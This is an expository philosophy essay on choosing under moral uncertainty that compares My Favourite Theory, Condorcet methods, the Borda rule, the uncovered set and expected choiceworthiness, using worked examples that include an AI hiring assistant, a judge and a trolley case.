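Samuelson thought neutrality absurd for societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with two men, Peter and Paul, each of whom wants more money for himself. In one case Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and in the other the reverse is true. Taking money from Peter to give to Paul divides their preferences the same way in both cases. A rule based only on the pattern of preferences must therefore approve both transfers or neither, although one takes from the rich and the other from the poor.

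That objection works because the men's preferences leave out something that matters morally. It is harder to make when the voters are moral theories, because a theory's ranking is supposed to reflect everything that matters according to that theory. If the assistant thinks it is worse to take from the poor, some theory it gives credence to should already rank the two transfers differently. If none does, its list of theories is incomplete, and it should add one that does.

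A rule that doubles the weight of consequentialism in medical decisions violates neutrality, because it can give different verdicts on a medical choice and a hiring choice that divide the theories in the same way. The rule also incorporates the first-order ethical view that consequences matter more in medicine than in hiring. An agent that finds this view plausible can give credence to a theory that contains it. If the agent builds the view into the rule instead, the view affects every medical decision, however little evidence there is for it.

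Simplicity might reasonably count for more in physics than in ecology, so Morreau does not expect scientists to be neutral across all fields. But he thinks treating similar cases alike is part of choosing on principle. Someone has to decide which cases are similar, though, and for moral theories that will often be a moral question. Virtue theorists and consequentialists may well disagree about whether hiring a relative is a routine case of hiring.

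The agent's prospects of learning provide a better reason for breaking neutrality. An agent that expects to improve its credences might require more support before taking a step it cannot undo. This reason concerns evidence, not which theory is true. However, a theory may already rank the reversible option higher because it leaves room to correct mistakes, in which case requiring more support counts the same consideration twice.

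An agent can break neutrality more cleanly by using the positions of the other options in each theory's ranking. Suppose virtue theory places ten options between x and y but none between z and w. A rule that scores options by their position can then treat the two pairs differently, even if every theory ranks x above y just when it ranks z above w. Using this rule requires no moral opinion beyond the theories' rankings, but its verdicts depend on which other options are on the list. If the theories also give meaningful sizes for the gaps between options, the agent can use those instead. So Hurley's argument removes Arrow's domain condition, but an agent that has a rich set of options and uses only pairwise comparisons still faces much the same impossibility.

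### Acting on the most credible theory

An agent could also accept a dictator by following the theory most likely to be right, as Gracely advises. Philosophers call this view *My Favourite Theory*. If credences are fixed and no theories tie for first place, the agent always adopts the most credible theory's ranking. This rule violates non-dictatorship but satisfies Arrow's other four conditions: it applies to every profile, always produces a ranking, respects unanimity, and compares any two options independently of any third.

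Non-dictatorship is easy to defend in politics because a dictator overrides other people, but nobody is wronged when an agent overrules virtue theory. Okasha defends the condition for scientific theories by arguing that several criteria are relevant, and the same could be said of Hurley's conflicting values, which may all matter at once. Among rival moral theories, however, at most one complete theory is correct, and an agent that knew which it was would have no reason to give the others any weight.

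The favourite theory's position also depends on evidence. If a good argument lowers the assistant's credence in consequentialism from 0.4 to 0.2, another theory becomes the dictator. Arrow's definition does not account for this, because it considers changes in the rankings while the credences stay fixed. A dictator that arguments can remove seems less objectionable than one that remains whatever anyone learns. But that does not mean the most credible theory should decide everything when the agent thinks it is probably false.

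Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue that the view prescribes consistent choices over time and needs no intertheoretic comparisons. They say that its main rivals either need such comparisons or are open to moral analogues of money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off than at the start, even though the agent prefers to make each trade.

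For example, suppose that in the hiring cycle the assistant has provisionally chosen B, and that each change of mind delays the appointment by a day, which all three theories count as a small loss. Under credence-weighted majority, it switches from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B. It then hires B three days late, which is worse on every theory than hiring B at once. Under My Favourite Theory, it would switch from B to C, the first choice of consequentialism, and stop there.

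MacAskill and his co-authors are unconvinced by arguments of this kind. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, notes that they favourably cite a proposal by Arif Ahmed on how agents can regulate their own choices. Gustafsson thinks the proposal fails if an agent reasons even a little way back from its last choice.

The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores the stakes. Suppose one theory is slightly more credible than its rival. It values two options at 5 and 4, while the rival values them at 1 and 4. The first theory's preference seems small and the rival's seems large, so it seems wrong to follow the first. Gustafsson replies that this objection relies on comparing values across theories, and he doubts there is a non-arbitrary way to do that.

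### When new evidence changes the favourite

In the same 2022 paper, however, Gustafsson withdrew his support for the view. His argument turns on the fact that evidence can replace the favourite. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two interval-scale theories, T₁ and T₂. A newly published paper contains a strong argument for one of them, and the agent does not yet know which. Reading it will raise the agent's credence in that theory to, say, 0.6. The choice it then faces also depends on what the paper argues:

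| The paper supports | Option | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T₁ | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T₂ | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T₂ | Down | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory tells the agent to go up in both cases, since up is better according to whichever theory has just become more credible. But consider the plan before the agent reads the paper. The probability that T₁ is true and the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of T₁ gives 0.6, the probability that the paper supports T₁ if T₁ is true. On T₁, the expected value of always going up is therefore

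0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

while always going down is worth 4. The figures on T₂ are the same by symmetry. The agent can thus be certain that its plan has a lower expected value than the alternative on the correct theory, whichever theory that is. This calculation compares values only within each theory, so a defender of My Favourite Theory cannot dismiss it as resting on arbitrary units.

Because it may seem strange that the stakes depend on what the paper argues, Gustafsson gives a second case in which a separate chance event sets them. With the same change in credence, My Favourite Theory's plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, and the alternative has 6.

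The agent could avoid the loss by making a plan at the start and keeping to it. Gustafsson objects that it would then ignore moral evidence it received later. He also sees no reason why its credences at one moment should govern all its later choices.

Other methods share this problem with My Favourite Theory. Without a common unit, the agent knows only that two theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible, and Gustafsson thinks a conscientious agent could then only follow the more credible one. His argument also applies to several voting and normalisation methods when they consider only the options currently available. An agent can avoid the problem by fixing an exchange rate between the theories and maximising expected value, even if the rate is arbitrary. Gustafsson concludes that this may be the best approach available, unless rationality requires certainty in one moral theory.

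His argument requires theories that measure how much better one option is than another, because expected value is undefined without those differences. It therefore does not apply to an agent like the hiring assistant, whose theories only rank options. For such an agent, one has to test My Favourite Theory in other ways.

### The Judge case

MacAskill and his co-authors discuss a case called "Judge", which has this structure:

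| Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35% | A > B > C |
| 34% | B > C > A |
| 31% | C > B > A |

For example, A could be convicting a defendant the judge believes is innocent, in order to prevent a riot, while B is ordering a retrial and C is acquitting him. My Favourite Theory selects A, even though the judge thinks it 65% likely that A is the worst option and is certain that B is at least second best. B beats A by 65 to 35 and C by 69 to 31. If one percentage point of credence moved from the first theory to the second, My Favourite Theory would select B instead.

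The case for B is that it is more likely than not to be the more choiceworthy option in each comparison. A defender could object that the theories are ordinal, so "second best" on the first theory could mean almost as good as A or far worse. That is true, but the case for B does not depend on the size of any gap. Credence-weighted majority also ranks the options B > C > A without a cycle, so there is no money pump here. An agent could prefer B in this case and still need another method for the cases that do cycle.

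The judge would not overrule anyone by convicting, since no theory has a right to a share in the decision. But she would ignore her other evidence. The theories that make up the other 65% of her credence all rank A worst, and My Favourite Theory would select A however they ranked the options. A dictator can therefore be objectionable within one mind too, because the agent wastes evidence rather than because it treats anyone unfairly.

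### How many theories there are

My Favourite Theory also needs a way to decide whether two versions of a theory count as one theory or two. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rights theory, so it follows utilitarianism. It then notices that its credence in utilitarianism is split equally between a version on which only pleasure matters and one on which satisfying people's preferences matters. If these count as separate theories, each has 0.3, so the rights theory becomes the favourite and the verdict reverses, even if both versions recommend the same option. Credence-weighted majority avoids this problem because the two versions still contribute a total of 0.6 whenever they agree.

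Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that an agent should treat two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if it is certain that it will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill replied with the example of an agent who is almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure how much extra weight to give to people who are worse off. If a credence of 0.99 is spread evenly over a hundred versions of prioritarianism, each has 0.0099, and utilitarianism with 0.01 is the favourite. The agent must then follow utilitarianism even where all hundred versions of prioritarianism oppose it.

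Gustafsson replies that if the hundred versions really belong together, there must be some principled way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. If the complaint is only that a theory with tiny credence should never prevail, he answers that this idea also produces cycles. Suppose there are a hundred equally credible theories and a hundred options. The first theory ranks the options from 1 to 100, the second ranks them from 2 to 100 and puts 1 last, and so on. Every option then beats the next by 99 to 1, and option 100 beats option 1 by the same margin. He adds that a theory may deserve to be penalised for containing an arbitrary number.

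Christian Tarsney has suggested grouping theories that share a unit, averaging within each group, and following the most credible group. This would put the hundred versions of prioritarianism in one group if their values were comparable. It doesn't help with ordinal theories, because they have no units.

Gustafsson and Torpman's principle specifies how to count theories, but it makes present verdicts depend on choices the agent may face later. Suppose the two versions of utilitarianism, each with a credence of 0.3, differ only about animals, and a hiring assistant is certain that it will only ever recruit salespeople. It counts them as one theory and hires whomever utilitarianism favours. If the company might later use the same assistant to plan a farm, the assistant counts the versions separately and follows the rights theory in choosing the salesperson, even though the applicants and the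 arguments for each theory have not changed.

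## Voting by rank: Condorcet methods, the Borda rule and the uncovered set

My Favourite Theory uses only one theory's ranking. A similar rule, *My Favourite Option*, chooses the option that is most likely to be best, so it adds together the credences of theories with the same first choice. Two versions of utilitarianism that recommend the same applicant then count for exactly as much as one combined theory would. But My Favourite Option still selects conviction in the Judge case, because it doesn't use any theory's ranking below first place.

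Voting theorists have designed many rules that use whole rankings and still produce a winner when majorities cycle. By Arrow's theorem, each of these rules must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions, usually independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Condorcet methods

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in pairwise comparisons, as the retrial does in the Judge case. A *Condorcet extension* is any rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. MacAskill and colleagues call these rules the gold standard of voting theory. The rules differ in how they select an option when there is no Condorcet winner.

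The *Simpson–Kramer method* is one of the simplest. The size of a defeat is the credence on the winning side minus the credence on the losing side. The method finds each option's biggest defeat and ranks the options by it, with the smallest first. For the hiring assistant:

| Applicant | Loses to | Credence | Size of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 30 to 70 | 40 |
| B | A | 30 to 70 | 40 |
| C | B | 40 to 60 | 20 |

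C gets the job, whatever order the assistant opens the files in. MacAskill and colleagues think this is intuitively the right answer. The three rankings are rotations of one another, so each applicant comes first, second and last exactly once. They see nothing except credence to separate the applicants, so they think the ranking with the most credence should prevail.

### Updating consistency

MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless reject Simpson–Kramer because it violates a condition they propose, called *updating consistency*. An election usually has a fixed list of voters, but an agent that learns about ethics keeps changing how much weight it gives each theory. Suppose a theory and the overall verdict both rank x above y. If the agent then raises its credence in that theory and lowers its credences in the others in proportion, updating consistency requires that the verdict still rank x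 above y.

In the test case "Tactical Decisions", Jane, a military commander, must take aid to a distant town through enemy territory and has four options. Each side has 100 soldiers.

- A: bomb a hospital as a distraction. Ten civilians die, and all the soldiers on both sides survive.
- B: bomb an ammunition factory. Ten engineers die, and 90 soldiers on each side survive.
- C: go through moderately armed. 75 soldiers on each side survive.
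- D: go through heavily armed. 95 of her soldiers survive, and none of the enemy's.

She divides her credence among five theories, and then hears new arguments for the last one:

| Theory | Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A > B > C > D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| Partialist consequentialism | D > A > B > C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D > A > C > B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
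| Moderate non-consequentialism | B > C > D > A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C > D > B > A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The pairwise results, in sixteenths and then in twentieths, are:

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 11 to 5 | A wins 11 to 9 |
| A against C | A wins 11 to 5 | A wins 11 to 9 |
| A against D | D wins 11 to 5 | D wins 15 to 5 |
| B against C | B wins 12 to 4 | B wins 12 to 8 |
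| B against D | B wins 9 to 7 | D wins 11 to 9 |
| C against D | C wins 10 to 6 | C wins 14 to 6 |

Before the update, the biggest defeats of A, B, C and D are 6, 6, 8 and 4 sixteenths, so Simpson–Kramer selects D. Afterwards they are 10, 2, 4 and 8 twentieths, so the method selects B. (A footnote in the book gives C's defeat as 5 and has D losing to B, but the winner is the same.) The thoroughgoing theory ranks D above B, so an argument for that theory has moved Jane to an option it ranks lower.

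This happens because the method compares options only by their worst results. D's worst result is against C, which the thoroughgoing theory ranks above D, so extra credence in that theory makes D's defeat bigger. B's worst result was against A, which the theory ranks last, so the extra credence makes B's defeat smaller.

Simpson–Kramer cannot fail in this way with only three options, so the hiring assistant avoids the problem as long as it has only three applicants. If a theory ranks x above y, then either x is first or y is last. If x is first, extra credence in the theory reduces all of x's defeats, and y's biggest defeat cannot shrink by more than x's does. If y is last, extra credence increases all of y's defeats, and x's biggest defeat cannot grow by more than y's does.

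A more elaborate Condorcet method would not help Jane. The Schulze method and Ranked Pairs, which resolve cycles by comparing chains of victories, also select D before the update and B after it. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more candidates and enough voters, every Condorcet extension has elections in which some voter gets a worse result by voting than by abstaining. MacAskill and colleagues apply a version of his result to moral uncertainty and conclude that no Condorcet extension satisfies updating consistency.

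A defender of Simpson–Kramer could answer that D's loss is not absurd, because the new argument favours C over D as well as D over B. But C, which gained most from the argument, does not win either. The theories here give only rankings, so only those rankings and the theories' credibility should matter. It is hard to see how support for a theory that ranks D above B could count, overall, in favour of B.

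### The Borda rule

In *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, his interview with Muehlhauser, MacAskill names updating consistency as his key reason for preferring the *Borda rule*. Under this rule, each theory gives an option one point for every option that it ranks lower. The agent multiplies the points by its credence in the theory, adds them up and chooses the option with the highest total. For the hiring assistant, with credences in percentage points:

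| Applicant | Virtue theory (30) | Non-consequentialism (30) | Consequentialism (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 30 | 0 | 1 × 40 | 100 |
| B | 1 × 30 | 2 × 30 | 0 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 1 × 30 | 2 × 40 | 110 |

C wins again. Adding up the credence behind each applicant in its pairwise comparisons gives the same totals. C has 40 against B and 70 against A, for a total of 110. Simpson–Kramer uses only an option's worst comparison, while Borda adds up all of them.

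In the Judge case, Borda gives the retrial 134 points, acquittal 96 and conviction 70. In Tactical Decisions, A leads before the update with 27 points, followed by B with 26, D with 24 and C with 19. After the update, D has 32, C has 31, B has 30 and A has 27. The ranking before the update is the reverse of the thoroughgoing theory's, and the ranking after the update differs from that theory's only in the order of C and D. The book puts B ahead of C after the update because it mistakenly gives the thoroughgoing theory a weight of 4 instead of 5.

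Borda satisfies updating consistency because the totals are weighted sums. Let G be x's lead over y in the overall count, and let g be x's lead over y in one theory's own points. Moving a fraction t of the agent's credence to that theory, in proportion from all the theories, changes the overall lead to

(1 − t) × G + t × g

If x is ahead on both counts, G and g are positive, so the new lead is positive too.

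A theory also needs more credence to control the verdict under the Borda rule than under credence-weighted majority, where more than half is enough. With three options, the dominant theory may rank x one place above y while the other theories rank y two places above x. The dominant theory is therefore guaranteed to prevail only if its credence is more than twice the others' combined credence, or more than two-thirds of the total. With m options, the threshold is (m − 1)/m.

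Updating consistency is harder to satisfy when some of the theories measure the gaps between options. A natural plan is to average the theories that share a unit, and then enter the result in a Borda count alongside the ordinal theories. MacAskill and colleagues show what can go wrong. Suppose that an ordinal theory with a credence of 4/9 ranks A > B > C. Two other theories share a unit:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
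|---|---|---|---|---|
| First measuring theory | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Second measuring theory | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Their weighted average | 5/9 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The average counts as a block of 5/9 for C > B > A, so C wins. If the agent rejects the first measuring theory, which ranks A first, the ordinal theory has 4/7 of the remaining credence, so A wins.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore reject such multi-step procedures. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* tentatively defends them as the least bad way to combine theories that supply different kinds of information. Tarsney also pointed out to MacAskill and colleagues that a one-step procedure can fail in much the same way if the agent is also uncertain about the facts. MacAskill and colleagues suggest averaging over facts and moral theories together, and accept that this overrides any theory with its own rule for treating risk. Their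 approach thus also needs adjusting to satisfy the condition they use against Condorcet methods.

### The axioms behind Borda

Borda is one of many *scoring rules*, which give a fixed number of points for each position in a ranking. My Favourite Option is another, which gives one point for first place and none for the rest. All scoring rules satisfy updating consistency, by the same calculation as above, so we need another reason to choose Borda over the others.

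In 1974 the mathematician H. Peyton Young found a condition that Borda is the only scoring rule to satisfy. MacAskill and colleagues call it *cancellation*. It requires all the options to tie if, for every pair of options, the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the better one.

Cancellation is open to doubt. Suppose an agent splits its credence equally between a theory that ranks A > B > C and one that ranks C > B > A. Cancellation implies that all three options tie, but a cautious agent might prefer B, which neither theory ranks last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an agent should be risk-neutral when it can measure choiceworthiness, so it should be risk-neutral here too. However, risk neutrality is normally an attitude to some quantity, and ordinal theories do not supply one.

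Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, derives the Borda rule differently, by weakening Arrow's independence condition. Under his *modified independence*, the verdict on x and y must stay the same only when every voter still ranks them in the same order, with the same number of options between them.

Suppose that, in the running case, the assistant decides that virtue theory ranks B > A > C, not A > B > C. No theory's relative ranking of B and C has changed, but B's Borda total rises to 120 while C's stays at 110, so B now gets the job. This violates Arrow's condition but not Maskin's, because A now lies between B and C in virtue theory's ranking.

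Maskin makes the change because the options ranked between two others can be evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one to the other. Suppose an observer knows how a voter ranks x, y and z but not how strongly she feels, and has no prior reason to treat any option differently from the others. If z is between x and y, the gap between x and y is the whole distance from her favourite to her least favourite. If z is above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance, so the observer should expect it to be smaller.

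Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies modified independence together with six other conditions:

- It works for every profile of strict rankings.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- If x rises relative to y in someone's ranking, x does not fall relative to y in the verdict, and any tie between them breaks in x's favour.
- If several separate groups each produce the same strict verdict, its top option also comes top when the groups merge.
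- The verdict is continuous, so that if x is at least level with y in a series of profiles, it is also at least level in the profile that they approach.

Almost all familiar voting rules satisfy these six, so modified independence does most of the work.

An agent can meet the requirement to treat voters alike, even when its credences in theories are unequal, by treating each hundredth of its credence as one voter. The condition then requires only that the verdict depend on the total credence in the theories that give each ranking. Maskin leaves open which rules satisfy the remaining conditions when voters have different weights, but this approach gives every voter the same weight.

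With this reading, we can derive the assistant's verdict from the conditions without counting points, by adapting an argument Maskin gives for cycles. Suppose first that each of the three theories had exactly one-third of the credence. Relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A would only exchange the three rankings among equal groups of voters, so the profile, and with it the verdict, would stay the same. If the verdict ranked A above B, it would then also have to rank B above C and, after a second relabelling, C above A. That would be a cycle, so A and B must tie.

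Virtue theory and consequentialism both place A immediately above B. By modified independence, moving credence between those two theories doesn't change how A ranks against B, so A and B tie whenever credence in non-consequentialism is exactly one-third. If it is lower, A ranks above B.

In the assistant's case, one theory disagrees with the other two about each pair of applicants. The dissenting theory always places the pair two ranks apart, while the others place them one rank apart. Its credence therefore counts double under the Borda rule, and it prevails if it has more than one-third. Non-consequentialism and virtue theory have 0.3 each, so A stays above B and C stays above A despite their dissent. Consequentialism has 0.4, which is enough to put C above B. The Borda ranking is therefore C > A > B. Under majority rule, a dissenting theory needs more than one-half to prevail, so none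 does and the result is a cycle.

Maskin's argument from strength of preference suits some theories better than others. An AI that knows how a theory ranks the applicants, but hasn't yet worked out the sizes of the gaps between them, can treat the ranking as evidence about those sizes. But Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, notes that moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal", in which case strength of preference is irrelevant. If Kant's ethics is like this, the gap between murder and lying has no size, so the options ranked between them can't be evidence of one.

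### When an applicant withdraws

The Borda winner also depends on who else is on the shortlist. C wins when A, B and C are all candidates. If A withdraws before the assistant decides, B beats C by 60 to 40, because virtue theory and non-consequentialism both rank B above C.

This violates *contraction consistency*, which requires the best options to remain best when others are removed. Contraction consistency differs from Arrow's independence condition, which concerns changes in the theories' rankings while the list of options stays fixed.

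Any rule that selects one applicant from the cycle and follows the credence majority when only two remain shares Borda's problem. Whichever applicant the rule selects, another beats that one, so the rule has to switch if the third applicant withdraws. Simpson–Kramer also switches from C to B when A withdraws.

MacAskill and colleagues do not think the violation is serious. One worry is that it exposes the agent to money pumps, which they answer with Ahmed's arguments, though Gustafsson disputes those. The other is strategic voting, which is not a danger when the voters are theories. Neither reply explains why A's departure should count in favour of B over C. Maskin's rationale would explain this for theories whose gap sizes are hidden, since A's place in each ranking was evidence about B and C. But that evidence remains after A takes another job, so an assistant that remembers it should still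 hire C.

One solution is to count points over all conceivable options. MacAskill and colleagues call this a *broad* version of the rule, as opposed to a *narrow* one, which counts only the available options. Under the broad version, B and C keep their scores when A withdraws, so contraction consistency holds. But nobody knows how many conceivable options rank below hiring B. The verdict could also depend on imaginary applicants. Suppose the assistant adds ten whom non-consequentialism ranks between B and C, and whom the other theories rank below both. B would gain 300 points relative to C, turning C's lead of 20 into a deficit of 280.

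MacAskill and colleagues prefer the narrow version, partly because an agent can apply it, though they say they are not confident. A narrow rule still depends on how the agent draws up its list.

### How many options there are

A trolley case from the same book shows how much the list can matter. A runaway train is heading for five workers. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch to send the train towards one worker, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. She has credence in three theories:

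| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40 | Switch > push > nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 30 | Nothing > switch and push, which tie |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30 | Nothing > switch > push |

Because of the tie, an option's points are now the number of options below it minus the number above it. This change makes no difference to Borda's verdict when there are no ties. Now suppose Sophie notices that she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same effect:

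| Option | One way to flick the switch | Two ways |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 |
| Flick the switch | 50 | 50 for each way |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 |

Flicking the switch wins at first, but doing nothing wins once Sophie lists the switch twice. No theory regards the direction as morally relevant.

The hiring assistant has the same problem. With this way of counting, C has 20 points, A has 0 and B has −20. If the assistant lists B twice, once with a Monday start date and once with a Tuesday one, and every theory ranks the two dates equally, A has 40, C has 0 and each version of B has −20. The extra entry for B moves the job from C to A. Maskin's condition does not prevent this, because a near-duplicate can rank between two contenders on some theories but not on others.

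Adding exact duplicates of an option does not affect Simpson–Kramer, because they win and lose by the same margins as the original. In the trolley case, doing nothing beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, so every Condorcet extension selects it, however many ways there are to flick the switch. Borda initially selects switching because switching beats pushing by 70 to 0, while simple Kantianism ranks those two options equally.

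MacAskill and colleagues repair the Borda rule by adding a *measure*, which assigns each option a size. The sizes add up to 1, and dividing an option in two also divides its size. An option's points from a theory become the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If doing nothing, switching and pushing each have size 1/3, their scores are 13⅓, 16⅔ and −30. Dividing switching into two options of size 1/6 each leaves these scores unchanged. The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options, since sizes such as 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum.

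The repair prevents double counting, but someone has to choose the sizes. If p is the size of pushing the man, then switching's score minus that of doing nothing is

70p − 20

Switching wins if p is greater than 2/7 (about 0.29), and doing nothing wins if p is smaller. With three equal options p is 1/3, so switching wins, but it would lose if p were 1/4. The choice between switching and doing nothing therefore depends on the size of a third option that is no better than switching on any theory.

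Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that there is any natural way to fix such a measure without making the verdict depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. For example, an agent might measure an option by the number of physically different ways to carry it out. A wider footbridge would then provide more ways to push the man, which would make p larger and could lead Sophie to flick the switch, even though she was never going to push anyone. Giving every listed option the same size avoids this but brings back the question of what counts as one option.

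### Hidden numbers

Tarsney's other objection is that ordinal theories only rank options, but Borda implicitly assigns sizes to the gaps between them. It treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third.

The spacing between the points can decide the outcome. In Tactical Decisions, before Jane hears the new arguments, A wins when the four places are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. With 10, 3, 2 and 0, D wins with 71 points to A's 68. The second scoring also satisfies updating consistency and gives each place more points than the next. It violates cancellation, but as we saw, the defence of cancellation relies on risk neutrality about a quantity that ordinal theories lack.

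Borda totals can be calculated without assigning points to ranks, by summing credences from pairwise comparisons, which ordinal theories do provide. This makes the calculation look less artificial. But the sum still counts a victory over one option as much as a victory over any other. Nothing in the theories implies this equal weighting, so it needs a justification from outside them. MacAskill and colleagues accept that Borda scores do not measure choiceworthiness, and offer them only as a way to reach a decision.

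### The uncovered set

Tarsney's alternative, which uses neither points nor a measure, lets the agent choose any option in the *uncovered set*, the set of options that no other option covers. One option *covers* another if it beats that option and also beats everything that option beats. Duggan's *Uncovered Sets* (2011) distinguishes three main definitions, which agree when no two options tie in a pairwise comparison. Tarsney uses the political scientist Richard McKelvey's definition.

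When no pair ties, an option is uncovered if, for every rival, it beats either that rival or another option that beats that rival. The hiring assistant would find that C loses to B but beats A, who beats B. The same pattern holds for the other two applicants, so all three are uncovered, and the assistant may hire any of them.

When there is a Condorcet winner, it covers every other option and is the only permissible choice under the uncovered set rule. The rule therefore requires a retrial in the Judge case and doing nothing in the trolley case.

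According to Tarsney, the uncovered set mostly avoids the force of MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods. In Tactical Decisions, for example, B covers C before the update, so A, B and D are permissible. After the update, A covers B, so A, C and D are permissible. The new argument for the thoroughgoing theory makes that theory's favourite, C, permissible, and D is permissible both times.

The result is partly bad according to that theory, because B has dropped out while A, which the theory ranks lower, remains. But the verdict did not rank B above A before the update, so the change does not violate updating consistency as MacAskill and colleagues define it.

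The drawback is that the rule often leaves the choice open. It permits three of Jane's four options at each stage, and all of the hiring assistant's, so the assistant has to choose whom to hire without guidance from the theories.

The rule can also permit options that look clearly inferior. Suppose the assistant's credences in virtue theory, non-consequentialism and consequentialism are 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A beats B by 98 to 2, B beats C by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 51 to 49. This is still a cycle, so all three applicants are uncovered. The rule therefore allows the assistant to hire B even though it is 98% confident that A is better. To exclude B, it would have to consider the sizes of the defeats, as Simpson–Kramer and Borda do.

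## Weighing theories by strength: expected choiceworthiness and the choice of scale

Voting rules use only the theories' rankings. Now suppose that the hiring assistant's three theories also measure the gaps between applicants, and that it has written down their scores:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 0.3 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Non-consequentialism | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
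| Consequentialism | 0.4 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The rankings have not changed, but the scores also show how far apart the options are. Consequentialism, for example, places A only just below C. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that use only rankings, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that adding scores is not enough by itself to avoid the impossibility.

### Scores without a shared unit

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states Sen's result in modern form. The rule now takes in a list of scoring functions, u₁, …, uₙ, and still returns a ranking. It must work for every possible list, satisfy weak Pareto and have no dictator. Independence now requires the verdict on two options to depend only on the scores of those two. Finally, because each theory's unit and zero point are free, the verdict must stay the same when we replace each uᵢ with

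aᵢ × uᵢ + bᵢ

where every theory may have its own positive aᵢ and its own bᵢ. Sen showed that no rule meets all these conditions when there are at least three options.

With only two options in view, rescaling a theory's scores can turn any gap into any other gap in the same direction. The rule can therefore use only which option each theory ranks higher, so Arrow's proof applies. A third option would give the gap a meaningful size relative to other gaps. For example, virtue theory's gap between B and C is four times its gap between A and B. But under independence, the rule can't use C's scores when comparing A with B. Sen remarked that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons", where cardinality means having measured gaps.

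If all the theories share a unit, every aᵢ must be the same number, and adding up the scores then satisfies the remaining conditions. Arrow and Sen both took the lack of comparisons to be the main cause of the impossibility. Most social choice theorists now add that a rule can also avoid the impossibility by giving up independence, as the Borda rule does. Baccelli argues that these two solutions are more alike than they seem, because relaxing independence allows comparisons between individuals that the full condition rules out.

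Roberts (2006) points out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when levels and differences of wellbeing can be compared between people, the rules available to a society must still ignore a range of questions about distribution. This matters less among moral theories, since nobody is worse off merely because the option a theory ranks highest is not chosen.

### Expected choiceworthiness

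The *expected choiceworthiness* of an option is the average of its scores across the theories, weighted by credence. If pᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i and CWᵢ(x) is the score that theory gives to option x, then

EC(x) = p₁ × CW₁(x) + p₂ × CW₂(x) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(x)

and the agent chooses the option with the highest total. If the hiring assistant's scores share a unit, A gets 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6, B gets 5.4 and C gets 4.6. A therefore gets the job, although Simpson–Kramer and Borda both chose C. A is nearly the best applicant according to consequentialism, and the rankings concealed this.

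Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli and Ralph Wedgwood have defended versions of this rule, as have MacAskill and Ord in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*. The main argument for it is that moral uncertainty resembles uncertainty about facts. Consider a variant of the case of Susan, the doctor with one vial and three patients. She is sure that chimpanzees matter as much as people, but thinks it equally likely that the drug works on chimpanzees and that it has no effect on them:

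| Option | If the drug works on chimpanzees | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the drug | 199 | 99 | 149 |
| Give the man everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Give the chimpanzees everything | 200 | 0 | 100 |

Under standard decision theory, she should take the average and split the drug. The numbers are identical in the original case, where she knows the drug works but doubts whether chimpanzees matter. It would be odd if she should hedge against one doubt and ignore the other. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr writes the rule as a single sum over combinations of a state of the world and a moral theory, so an agent can handle both kinds of uncertainty at once.

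In the factual version, one moral theory supplies every number in the table, so all the numbers share a unit, but in the moral version each column comes from a different view. Susan's two views still share a unit because they disagree only about chimpanzees, but the hiring assistant's theories may not. If the assistant triples non-consequentialism's scores, B wins with 11.4 points to A's 6.6. If it multiplies consequentialism's scores by seven, C wins by 28.6 to 28.2. Neither change affects any theory's ranking or the relative sizes of the gaps within a theory, so any of the three applicants can get the job, depending on the units. Carr compares averaging such numbers to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

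### Looking for a shared unit

Some comparisons do seem easy, as in Susan's case, and MacAskill and colleagues use similar cases against philosophers who reject all intertheoretic comparisons. Ross suggested extending the idea by finding two options whose difference the theories do not dispute and treating that difference as equal across the theories.

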